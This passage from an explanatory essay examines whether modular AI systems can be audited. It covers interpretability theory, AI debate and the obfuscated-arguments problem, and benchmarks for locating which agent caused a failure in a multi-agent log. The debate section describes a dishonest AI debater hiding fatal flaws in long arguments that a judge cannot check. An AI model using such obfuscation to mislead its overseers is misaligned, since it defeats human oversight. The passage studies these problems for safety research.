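Developers can avoid both steps by passing the numbers on directly, which researchers call latent communication. In principle this could make a multi-agent system faster and more accurate. It would also let end-task training adjust all the agents together, because small changes to numbers are much easier to optimise than changes to words. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected this kind of training to make components lose their separate meanings. Keeping the messages in words doesn't rule out the problem, since they can still carry information that a human reader would miss.

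A developer who switched to latent communication could still have each agent write a summary for the log. But the next agent would act on the numbers, so the summary would affect the result no more than the decorative labels did in the audited system. If an auditor corrected a mistake in the summary and reran the system, the answer would be the same.

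## What theory says about combining understandable parts

Most of the faults discussed so far were in a particular module or in a hidden connection between modules. Suppose the bank had ruled them all out, so that every report in its loan system was faithful, every module used only the reports, and the auditor understood each module completely. She might still not understand how the system decides. An example with two rules and two facts about the applicant shows why.

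### Two clear rules with an unclear combination

The bank checks whether an applicant has a car loan and whether she has a credit card. A history rule outputs "yes" if she has at least one of the two, as evidence that she is used to repaying debts. A burden rule outputs "yes" if she has at most one, to avoid too much debt. The bank approves the application if both rules output "yes".

| Car loan | Credit card | History rule | Burden rule | Decision |
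|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

A car loan can only help an applicant under the history rule and can only hurt her under the burden rule. In the decision, it helps applicants without a credit card and hurts those who have one. So although the auditor knows everything about both rules, she can't tell an applicant whether car loans count for or against people.

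She can still read the table and see that the bank approves applicants with exactly one debt. With thirty yes-or-no facts, the table would have more than a billion rows, so she would need a shortcut. The obvious shortcut for each rule works only if each fact has a fixed direction.

### Why a vote is harder to explain than a rule

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) formalize this observation in a set of theorems in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. They study ensembles, which are groups of models that decide by voting. They count a model as interpretable if a computer can produce explanations of its answers efficiently, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

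One kind of explanation they consider is a *sufficient reason*, a set of facts that settles the answer whatever the other facts are. Under the history rule, "has a car loan" is a sufficient reason for "yes", because the credit card no longer matters. In the combined decision, it isn't a sufficient reason for any answer. In symbols, if f is the model and x the applicant's facts, a set S of facts is sufficient if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every possible value z of the remaining facts. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her income and the sum she asked for, an auditor might want to check that no change to the rest of her file would have led to approval.

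For some models this check is easy. A linear model gives each fact a number of points, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. The auditor keeps the facts in S as they are and sets every other fact to the value that most favours the opposite answer. If the answer doesn't change, S is sufficient. This takes only one calculation. For a decision tree, she follows every branch that agrees with the facts in S and looks for one that ends in a different answer. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

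Neither method works for a vote. In the loan example, the least favourable value of "car loan" depends on the credit card. Bassan and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no method can efficiently check a sufficient reason in all cases for ensembles of linear models or of decision trees (for trees, part of the result comes from earlier work). P = NP is a mathematical claim that most computer scientists believe to be false.

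Two linear models are already enough to make the problem hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up exactly to a target. For example, 3, 5, 8 and 13 can make 16 but not 19. This is easy to check for four numbers, but nobody knows an efficient method for every long list of large numbers. One linear model can test whether the selected numbers add up to at least the target, and another whether they add up to at most the target. Both votes are "yes" only if the total equals the target, so anyone who could always tell whether some set of facts leads to approval could also solve the subset-sum problem. The two loan rules are a tiny instance, in which both numbers and the target are 1.

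Decision trees are more manageable. Each tree sorts every applicant into one of its end points, or leaves. A computer can therefore go through all combinations of one leaf from each tree, discard any whose leaves contradict each other or the facts in S, and check the votes of the rest. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which a computer can search quickly, but a hundred such trees have 10²⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues find that, for a fixed number of trees, the time grows only as a power of the trees' size for four of the five kinds of explanation they studied. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is intractable even for a single tree, so some questions are hard to answer even about a model that people regard as transparent.

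An ensemble of many models remains intractable to explain even when each model is tiny, and Bassan and colleagues advise using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This is counterintuitive, because simpler parts would seem to make a system clearer. For neural networks, voting makes no fundamental difference, because a vote among several networks can be rewritten efficiently as a single network, which is already intractable to explain.

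These theorems have limited bearing on modular systems. They describe the worst case, and programs for solving logical problems often handle practical cases well. They also measure computing time, not human understanding, so a tree with 10,000 leaves counts as easy to explain even though few people would want to read it. Finally, they cover votes, whereas the bank's modules form a chain. Because a chain can end in a vote, no efficient method can exist for every chain, but a particular chain of three modules may be simple.

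The difficulty also concerns hypothetical applications. The auditor can confirm how the system reached an actual refusal by recomputing each rule's output for that applicant, which is easy even with a hundred trees. It is harder to work out what the system would have decided if the applicant's details had been different, which is what a rejected applicant usually wants to know.

### When explanations of the parts add up

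*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) describes models with diagrams in which boxes represent operations and wires represent what passes between them. An interpretation gives the boxes and wires meanings, for instance that one wire carries the brightness of an image. The parts have such meanings in diagrams of linear models, sets of rules and causal models. In a causal model, the boxes describe how causes produce effects. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have diagrams, but their internal boxes typically mean nothing to a reader.

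Some conclusions follow from the diagram alone. If no path leads from the postcode to the decision, changing only the postcode can't change the decision, whatever the boxes do. This is close to Drexler's argument that a component can't pass on information it never had. For most other questions, the reader needs to know what the boxes do. Tull and colleagues leave open how to train a model so that its parts acquire useful meanings.

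Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, tries the idea on small trained models that answer questions about stories such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk." Each word has its own component, and grammar determines how the components connect. Duneau shows that one can explain a trained model's behaviour by examining components separately and then in small combinations. The stories use restricted English without idioms or words whose meaning depends on context. Both are common in ordinary English, and knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone understand "kick the bucket".

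Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a stricter test called compositional faithfulness. The explanation of each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does. "The income module computes a mathematical function" is true but too vague to rebuild the module from. "The income module adds up the gross pay on the last three payslips and divides by three" would pass if it were accurate. Someone who has such an explanation for every module, and knows how the modules connect, can rebuild the whole system and predict its answers.

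The test depends on dividing the system in a sensible place. If the bank had one module for the left half of each payslip, where the labels are, and another for the right half, where the amounts are, an auditor could read perfect descriptions of both and still learn little about how the system finds the salary. Gauderis and colleagues also point out that splitting a system into simpler parts makes the diagram bigger, and a reader can't work through all the interactions in an extremely large one.

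Real explanations are rarely exact, so Gauderis and colleagues allow a tolerance, ε. If f is what a module does and f̂ is what a reader would reconstruct from the explanation, the difference between them must be at most ε:

d(f, f̂) ≤ ε for every module

The bank might require the income module's explanation to predict the module's output to within €10 on average. Someone has to decide which payslips to include in this average. If they are all ordinary, an explanation can pass and still be badly wrong about payslips with unusual bonuses.

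A limit on each module's error is not yet a limit on the error of the whole. Suppose that each module's explanation is off by at most ε, and that each module multiplies any error it receives by at most L. After n modules, the total error can reach

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ten modules, this comes to 10ε if L is 1, 1,023ε if L is 2, and less than 2ε if L is ½. The formula doesn't apply to a decision with a sharp cut-off, because an error of one euro in the income can change the outcome for an applicant at the threshold. An auditor should therefore want more precise explanations of modules that feed into a cut-off.

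Occasional failures add up as well. If each of ten modules reports faithfully in 95% of cases, and their failures are independent, all ten reports are faithful in 0.95¹⁰ of cases, or about 60%. With a hundred modules, the figure falls below 1%. For all ten reports to be faithful 95% of the time, each module would have to report faithfully about 99.5% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. The whole trace is faithful 95% of the time if the modules all fail on the same difficult cases, but only 50% of the time if no two ever fail on the same case. Leakage or a poor scan could easily make failures coincide. An unfaithful report also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. But the auditor usually can't tell from a trace whether it is faithful, so a high score for each module justifies much less confidence in the whole trace than it seems to.

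### Flaws that nobody can find

Research on AI debate deals with a case not yet covered here, in which someone is trying to mislead the auditor. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question that is too hard for a human judge. They break their arguments into smaller claims, and the judge follows one branch down to a claim small enough to check. Researchers hoped that the honest side could always lead the judge to the flaw in the other side's argument.

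*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials of this method, many of them about physics problems, with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors. A dishonest debater defending the claim that it has no factors can pick a number X and argue that there is no factor below X and no factor above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't tell which. If the judge picks one of them, the dishonest debater splits the range again. To identify the false claim every time, the honest debater would have to be able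 to find a factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust the argument. The physics arguments are more worrying. To build one, a debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and then argues that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has probably relied on several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

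Judges can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined each had 20 to 30 claims, even though the debaters had expanded less than half of the tree. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to favour the honest side. Almost every claim that the judge checks in an obfuscated argument turns out to be true, compared with every claim in an honest one.

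They conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. That requires the argument to be short, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. The same applies to long traces. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of the 1,000 reports in a trace at random. If one false report is enough to make the answer wrong, she has a 5% chance of finding it. If making the answer wrong takes 100 false reports, she will almost certainly find at least one.

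In the bank's system, the designers fixed the modules in advance, so nobody can choose the steps in order to hide a mistake. Systems in which a language model writes the program or the sub-questions lack this protection. Training such a model to produce traces that people find convincing could in principle favour obfuscated ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then selects a sub-claim and states whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process for that sub-claim. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check. The prover earns points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates, with more points for larger errors.

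This removes the need to find the flaw. Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still rate the main claim false, since those estimates are consistent with exactly one of the ten being false. Whichever sub-claim the prover selects is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point, so obfuscation helps the prover very little.

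Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover knows the correct answers to the sub-claims and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from gaining much on average, even if neither condition holds.

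Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them actually do. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If these are chosen at random, each favourable study has a ¼ probability of being discredited, and the conclusion is certain to fail. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to fail as each favourable study, so the argument has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. In a chain of reasoning where every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. If one of 1,000 steps is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong.

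The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting an obfuscated one, but this leaves unsolved Barnes and Christiano's original problem of how to recognise the correct ones. The proven saving over checking the whole argument applies only when ρ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims at each step, so it doesn't help with arguments in which every sub-claim must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's computing effort as comparable to the prover's, but their upper bound includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. For ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. An estimator might need far less computation in practice, but showing this would take experiments, and these results are purely mathematical. Three of the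 researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem.

### Can readable structure carry real capability?

A system made of understandable parts might not be able to do anything difficult, even if an auditor could follow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this and other objections in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes replies by Paul Christiano, who later worked on the debate experiments. Christiano had proposed starting with a trustworthy agent of limited ability, such as an imitation of a person who works for a single day. Many copies of the agent would divide a hard question among themselves. A new model would learn to imitate the whole group, then copies of that model would form the next group, and the process would repeat.

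Yudkowsky argued that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole, using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. Her taste in food has no effect on the dishes the room orders, because she doesn't know which symbols are about food. In the same way, a worker's good intentions can affect only what the worker understands, so if nobody in a group sees the overall plan, nobody can object to it.

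Yudkowsky also doubted that such a group could do advanced work in any other way. His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. Suppose each worker starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He couldn't see how they would invent the technique unless they were mechanically carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. Someone might then be able to read every step and still not know what the program was doing.

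Christiano agreed that these were real difficulties, and that a group of well-meaning agents could together carry out a harmful search for solutions. But he said his argument didn't assume that a system made of trustworthy parts is automatically trustworthy. He thought trouble comes from particular kinds of optimization, so he wanted to build weak agents that avoid them, then combine those agents without introducing them. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would expect different results. He also accepted a strict limit on overhead, since he thought even a tenfold slowdown would make the approach almost hopeless.

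The later experiments with isolated sub-questions partly support Yudkowsky, because isolation removed two-thirds of the accuracy that reasoning had added. But they used ordinary test questions and only one model, so they provide little evidence about whether a much larger group could invent something new.

Some writers go further and argue that a system with a fixed, understandable structure will either achieve very little or stop being understandable. They accept that people may know exactly how such a system stores facts and draws conclusions. But once it does impressive mathematics, most of what matters is in the content it has learned, and knowing the structure no longer explains the results. They compare this to knowing all the physical laws of a universe without understanding the life that has developed in it. A related argument is that programmers would need an enormous amount of code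 to write in every trivial fact, such as that tyres are usually black. They can keep the code short by having the system learn these facts, but the code that trains a language model is also short, and that doesn't make the model understandable. A theorem by Shane Legg also supports this view. It shows that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

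This is a good argument against expecting a short, elegant program to be both powerful and transparent. It is weaker against modular systems, because it doesn't show that what they learn can't be checked in parts. A large encyclopedia is complex, but a reader can check one entry without knowing the others. The argument's proponents don't prove that every capable system must fall on one side of their divide, and the old version of Stockfish is at least a narrow counterexample.

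Readable reasoning may also be far longer than the reasoning it replaces. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a computation may be short in a form that an AI system can check but impossibly long in a form that a human can judge. If the human version's length were the cube of the AI version's, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. Barnes and Christiano see the same problem in human experts, who are often justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

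Around 2020, safety researchers also debated the cost of understanding neural networks. A sceptic argued that the work grows at least in proportion to a network's size, and probably faster, because the modules in a trained network are hard to identify. By a rough estimate, researchers had spent ten person-years, or $2.5 million, on understanding one image classifier that cost about $50 to train. That would make understanding it 50,000 times as expensive as training it. The sceptic expected later work to be cheaper, but thought that even 100 times the training cost would be prohibitive.

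The researcher on the other side replied that nobody needs to understand every detail at once. Laptop manufacturers understand their products in layers, and someone working on one layer can rely on a simple description of the layer below. If a module doesn't quite match its description, developers can retrain it until it does. The sceptic answered that such descriptions always leave something out, and these gaps can hide serious problems. Developers of some large expert systems had a similar experience when their collections of readable rules became hard to maintain.

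After a third participant joined in, the sceptic concluded that the two of them had different projects in mind. The sceptic was thinking of people trying to take apart a large, finished network, while the third participant seemed to be thinking of developers who build small modules, understand each one, and use them to build larger ones. The sceptic agreed that understanding could keep pace with construction if developers worked this way, but objected that they would give up the advantages of training the whole system at once. A compromise would be to train a medium-sized network, work out what its modules do, and use them as parts of a more capable one.

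How fast the work grows depends largely on how the modules interact. If any two modules can affect each other, the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of modules, from 45 pairs among ten modules to 4,950 among a hundred. If each module receives reports from only two or three others, the number of interactions grows roughly in proportion to the number of modules. Gauderis and colleagues cite an encouraging theorem, which shows that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be divided into a manageable number of smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. The theorem guarantees that such parts exist, but not that they correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as income or job stability. For that, Gauderis and colleagues rely on a conjecture that most of the important behaviour of a capable system is understandable to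 humans, though they note that none of their formal results depend on it.

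## Studies of people and programs reading the reports

Even if a capable system can be divided into parts that people can understand, someone still has to read the reports and find the mistakes. The interventions on concept models don't test whether people can do this, because the researchers took the correct values from a list, while an auditor would first have to notice which value is wrong.

Studies of readers measure four things: whether they find a trace clear, whether they can predict what the system would decide in another case, whether they notice that a particular decision is wrong, and whether they can work out which module caused the error. A rejected applicant needs the bank's auditor to do the last two, but people can find a system clear and predictable and still miss its mistakes.

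### Clear reports and unnoticed failures

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) tested two of these outcomes on systems that answer questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. They trained two versions of a neural module network. One learned which module to use at each step from experts' programs, and the other learned this from the answers alone. They compared these with MAC, a network that also works in steps and shows which words and parts of the picture it is using, but repeats one general-purpose unit instead of choosing among named modules.

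The readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They rated the steps in 200 examples from each system on a scale from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In a separate test, they saw the steps without the final answer and judged whether the system would get the question right. The system had answered half of these examples wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

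| System | Clarity rating | Correct judgments of success or failure (%) | System's own accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, with experts' programs | 3.47 | 54.5 ± 6.9 | 96.5 |
| Modules, without experts' programs | 3.33 | 62.5 ± 6.7 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 ± 6.9 | 98.9 |

The workers found both modular versions much clearer than MAC. But they were little or no better at spotting failures than if they had guessed when using the version they rated clearest. They clearly beat guessing only with the version that had learned without experts' programs, and they did only six points better with it than with MAC. With 200 examples per system, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

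Hu and colleagues suspect that the version with experts' programs learned to display a sensible-looking sequence of modules that didn't reflect how it solved the problem. The eight-point gap between the two modular versions could also be due to chance, but their guess fits the later finding that modules can run in the right order without doing the jobs they are named for. Workers' clarity ratings may partly reflect length, because MAC always showed 12 steps, more than the modular system used on average.

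### When seeing the calculation makes people worse

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. The model started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version also used six other facts. Some participants saw this calculation and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

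In the first experiment, seeing the two-fact calculation made it much easier for participants to guess the model's prediction before it was shown. Their guesses were closer by about 0.9 standard deviations, based on the published test statistics. But they were no better at using the model. On ordinary apartments, they departed from its predictions as much as people given the eight-fact version as a black box, and on average both groups would have done better to copy the model.

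To test whether people would notice a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. The table shows how much *less* people corrected this price when they could see the calculation. The differences are in standard deviations, again derived from the test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Reduction in correction |
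|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People didn't have to guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No clear difference |

These effects are small to moderate, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if transparency exposed errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning supports this explanation because it removed the difference without giving people any information about the model. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a smaller difference of 0.16 remained despite the warning, though this may be due to chance.

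The third experiment suggests that, as a precaution, the bank could have the auditor read the payslips and form her own estimate before she opens the trace. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments differed in other ways and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to estimate first or later.

It's also doubtful how far the harm would extend to auditors. The participants were laypeople who priced one apartment after another, which resembles the work of a clerk who approves loans all day. An auditor investigates a specific complaint and has time to study the model. The researchers were in that position, and transparency helped them. They could see that the model added $350,000 to the price for every bathroom, so they knew what kind of apartment would make it fail. The model was also a single sum rather than a modular system, so the result applies most directly to something like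 the bank's decision module.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

*Failure attribution* means identifying the module and the step that caused a wrong result. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 records of multi-agent systems failing at realistic tasks, many of which involve looking things up on the web. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question, and these records have at most 10 steps. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a general-purpose system whose developers designed its five agents by hand.

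The benchmark asks for the *decisive error*. Let τ be the original run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent active at step t had acted correctly. The decisive error is at the earliest step for which this would have turned failure into success:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

This can make the answer depend on a convention. Suppose the bank's income and stability modules both err, and correcting either report alone would lead to an approval. Both modules are then decisive, and the benchmark would attribute the failure to the income module only because it ran first. If approval requires both corrections, and the stability module would repeat its mistake after the income report was corrected, neither module is decisive.

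Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per log. When an agent had searched the web without success, the experts had to visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their labels, and they settled these through discussion. The labels are therefore careful opinions about what would have happened, so even a perfect method might not match all of them.

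Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows, as percentages, how often it named the right agent and the right step when it wasn't told the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
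|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

When GPT-4o read the whole log, it found the right agent about half the time but was worse than random at finding the right step. Having the correct answer to the original question helped, though an auditor often won't have it. With that answer, the step-by-step method found the right step in 25.5% of the short logs.

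The methods were more useful for spotting patterns. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. That would help a developer decide what to repair first, but not a customer who wants to know about her own case.

Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group of single models. Hu and colleagues compared their two modular versions with a single model, MAC, but it was more accurate than either of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues only varied how they presented one kind of model. So none of these studies compares auditors of a modular system with auditors of an equally capable single model, and none tests the central claim that modular traces make mistakes easier to find.

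### Why long traces are expensive to read

Accuracy fell as the Magentic-One logs got longer. For logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods were close to 0% at finding the exact step. In a long log, many steps can separate a mistake from its first visible effect, and the steps in between may look wrong only because they build on the mistake. To tell the original mistake from the steps that build on it, a reader has to compare each step with the material it received.

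A reader who rereads everything up to each step before judging it must read 55 steps' worth of text for a log of 10 steps, and 5,050 for a log of 100. Repeated halving requires less reading, about twice the length of the log, because the reader reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on. The token counts measured for Magentic-One fit this well. Reading a log once took about 17,000 tokens, halving took 35,000, and going step by step took 88,000. But with halving, the reader must decide which half contains the mistake before finding it, and will miss it after one wrong choice.

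Zhang and colleagues also tried naming the agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps. This found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 4.4% for a single reading, but used almost nine times as many tokens.

An approximate location may be enough for a human auditor who can check the neighbouring steps. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, a single reading was close enough in 43.1% of the Magentic-One logs. The auditor would then have up to 11 steps to check, and in more than half of the logs the mistake would not be among them.

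### Automated readers in 2026

Newer models are far better at finding the right step. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the short logs in one piece, and it found the step 46.4% of the time.

They then changed the log's layout. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised this to 48.8%. Adding a summary of what each group received and produced, with links showing where later steps had reused faulty work, raised it to 52.0%. The full system reached 55.2% for the step and 71.2% for the agent. In it, one agent builds a map of the log, and another follows the links backwards from the failure and checks them against the original text.

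Layout mattered much more for weaker models. Grouping alone raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 20.6% to 48.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 19.8% to 45.2%, although the logs contained the same evidence. This supports Muehlhauser's 2013 suspicion that a system's transparency depends partly on the interface people use to inspect it. Bakish and colleagues didn't test whether human auditors would benefit as much.

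The Magentic-One logs, which are longer, are still hard. The full system found the right step in 29.3% of cases and the right agent in 63.8%. CHIEF, a rival system from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), matched it on steps and reached 72.4% on agents when it used DeepSeek-V3.2. When Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF with Claude Opus 5, it found the right agent in only 51.7% of cases, so a bank couldn't assume that a method would stay as accurate with a different model.

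Bakish and colleagues also report that their system came within three steps of the mistake in 84% of the short logs. This standard is lenient, because the short logs have at most 10 steps and a window of three steps on either side of the mistake can cover seven of them.

Two papers from October 2026 claim further gains. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how a mistake spreads from step to step and look separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This yields up to four possible causes, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. They report step accuracy 4.40 points above the previous best on the short logs and 3.45 points above it on the Magentic-One logs, where the gain amounts to only two of the 58 logs.

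Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, report larger gains over the strongest competing method they tested, 5.65 points on the short logs and 9.19 on the others. Even if the 9.19 points were added to the 29.3% that Bakish and colleagues reached, the system would still miss the right step in about three out of five Magentic-One logs.

ReCast is also awkward for the modular proposal because it is one of the most accurate ways of searching a readable trace, yet it relies on a network that isn't readable. A language model processes the trace without being asked for a diagnosis, and a second network uses the numbers inside the model to score each step. Jin and colleagues trained this second network on about 2,500 successful and failed runs. The result is the number of the most suspicious step, with no reason attached. That can save an auditor a lot of reading, but she has to work out for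 herself what went wrong there, and if the step looks fine to her, she has no argument to examine.

### Agreeing on what went wrong

Cemri and colleagues (2025) asked what kinds of failure occur, without requiring a single guilty step. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they analysed 150 traces with expert annotators and arrived at 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of the result. The annotators' agreement, κ, was 0.88. This measure corrects for agreement by luck:

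κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the annotators agreed and pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A value of 0.88 is high and means that their agreement was 88% of the way from chance to perfect. People can evidently agree well on the kind of failure, but this doesn't show that they would agree on the step.

The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled them, so the experts' agreement doesn't show that those labels are reliable. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested whether language models could label entire debates between agents using a different list of failures, and found them too unreliable. The models sometimes recognised broad categories but struggled to follow the evidence, tie a failure to a particular turn, or decide whether a later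 reply had repaired an earlier mistake. An auditor would need all three. Cemri and colleagues may have had better results with their own list and instructions, so these results are a reason to check their labels rather than discard them.

Misalignment between agents is especially hard to attribute to one of them. Suppose a planning agent asks for "the applicant's income" and the income module returns the figure before tax when the planner needed it after tax. The request was vague, and the answer didn't resolve the ambiguity. Liao and colleagues assign responsibility in such cases by fixed rules, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. The rules make the verdicts consistent, but under other reasonable rules different agents would be at fault. Bakish and colleagues mention a newer benchmark that accepts several defensible answers for the same failure,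 which seems a better fit here.

### What an automated audit establishes

Some programs try to do the auditor's whole job. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads an agent's recorded trace after a task, gives ten scores for things such as planning, memory and choice of tools, and then names the stage that caused any failure.

AgentAudit's most useful feature is that it compares what a tool returned with the true value, and then compares the agent's answer with what the tool returned. If a flight costs 5,000 rupees but a tampered tool returns 8,000 and the agent repeats that figure, the tool is at fault. If the tool returns 5,000 but the agent reports 1,000, the agent is at fault. The bank's auditor did the same thing by hand when she compared the income report with the payslips.

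These comparisons need a true value, which the test environments store where the agent can't see it. A bank seldom has one, and it needs the income module because it doesn't already know every applicant's correct income. Many of the other scores depend partly or wholly on a language model's judgment.

Nag and colleagues tried AgentAudit on five models, with nine tasks each and one attempt per task. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all 45 traces, including its own, and received the highest average score, 95.1 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5 with 80.6. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out that the judge favoured itself. They don't report comparing the program's diagnoses with those of human experts, or planting known faults to see whether it would find them.

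At least one of AgentAudit's verdicts looks wrong. It gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scores of 91 and 90 on the trip-planning task, a control with no attack in it, yet put both in the category for agents that understand a malicious instruction and carry it out anyway. An auditor who read only the category would wrongly conclude that the task included an attack.

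## Records from systems in use

The readers in those studies received a complete trace and a question about it. When a system in use goes wrong, people have only the records its designers chose to keep, and sometimes they need to act before anyone has read them. The oldest evidence comes from expert systems, programs that apply rules that engineers and specialists wrote together.

### MYCIN's rules and the missing reasons

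MYCIN, a Stanford University program from the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. Hospitals never used it routinely, but it ran full consultations, and its developers took unusual care to make its reasoning readable. A doctor could type "WHY" in response to a question, such as whether the patient's defences were weakened. The program printed the rule that needed the answer, in this case a rule about whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second "WHY" led to a rule about steroids, and a third to a rule about which organism was causing the infection. These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules the program was applying.

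William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 paper, describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Clancey and his colleagues built a tutoring program called GUIDON. They expected this to be straightforward and were surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

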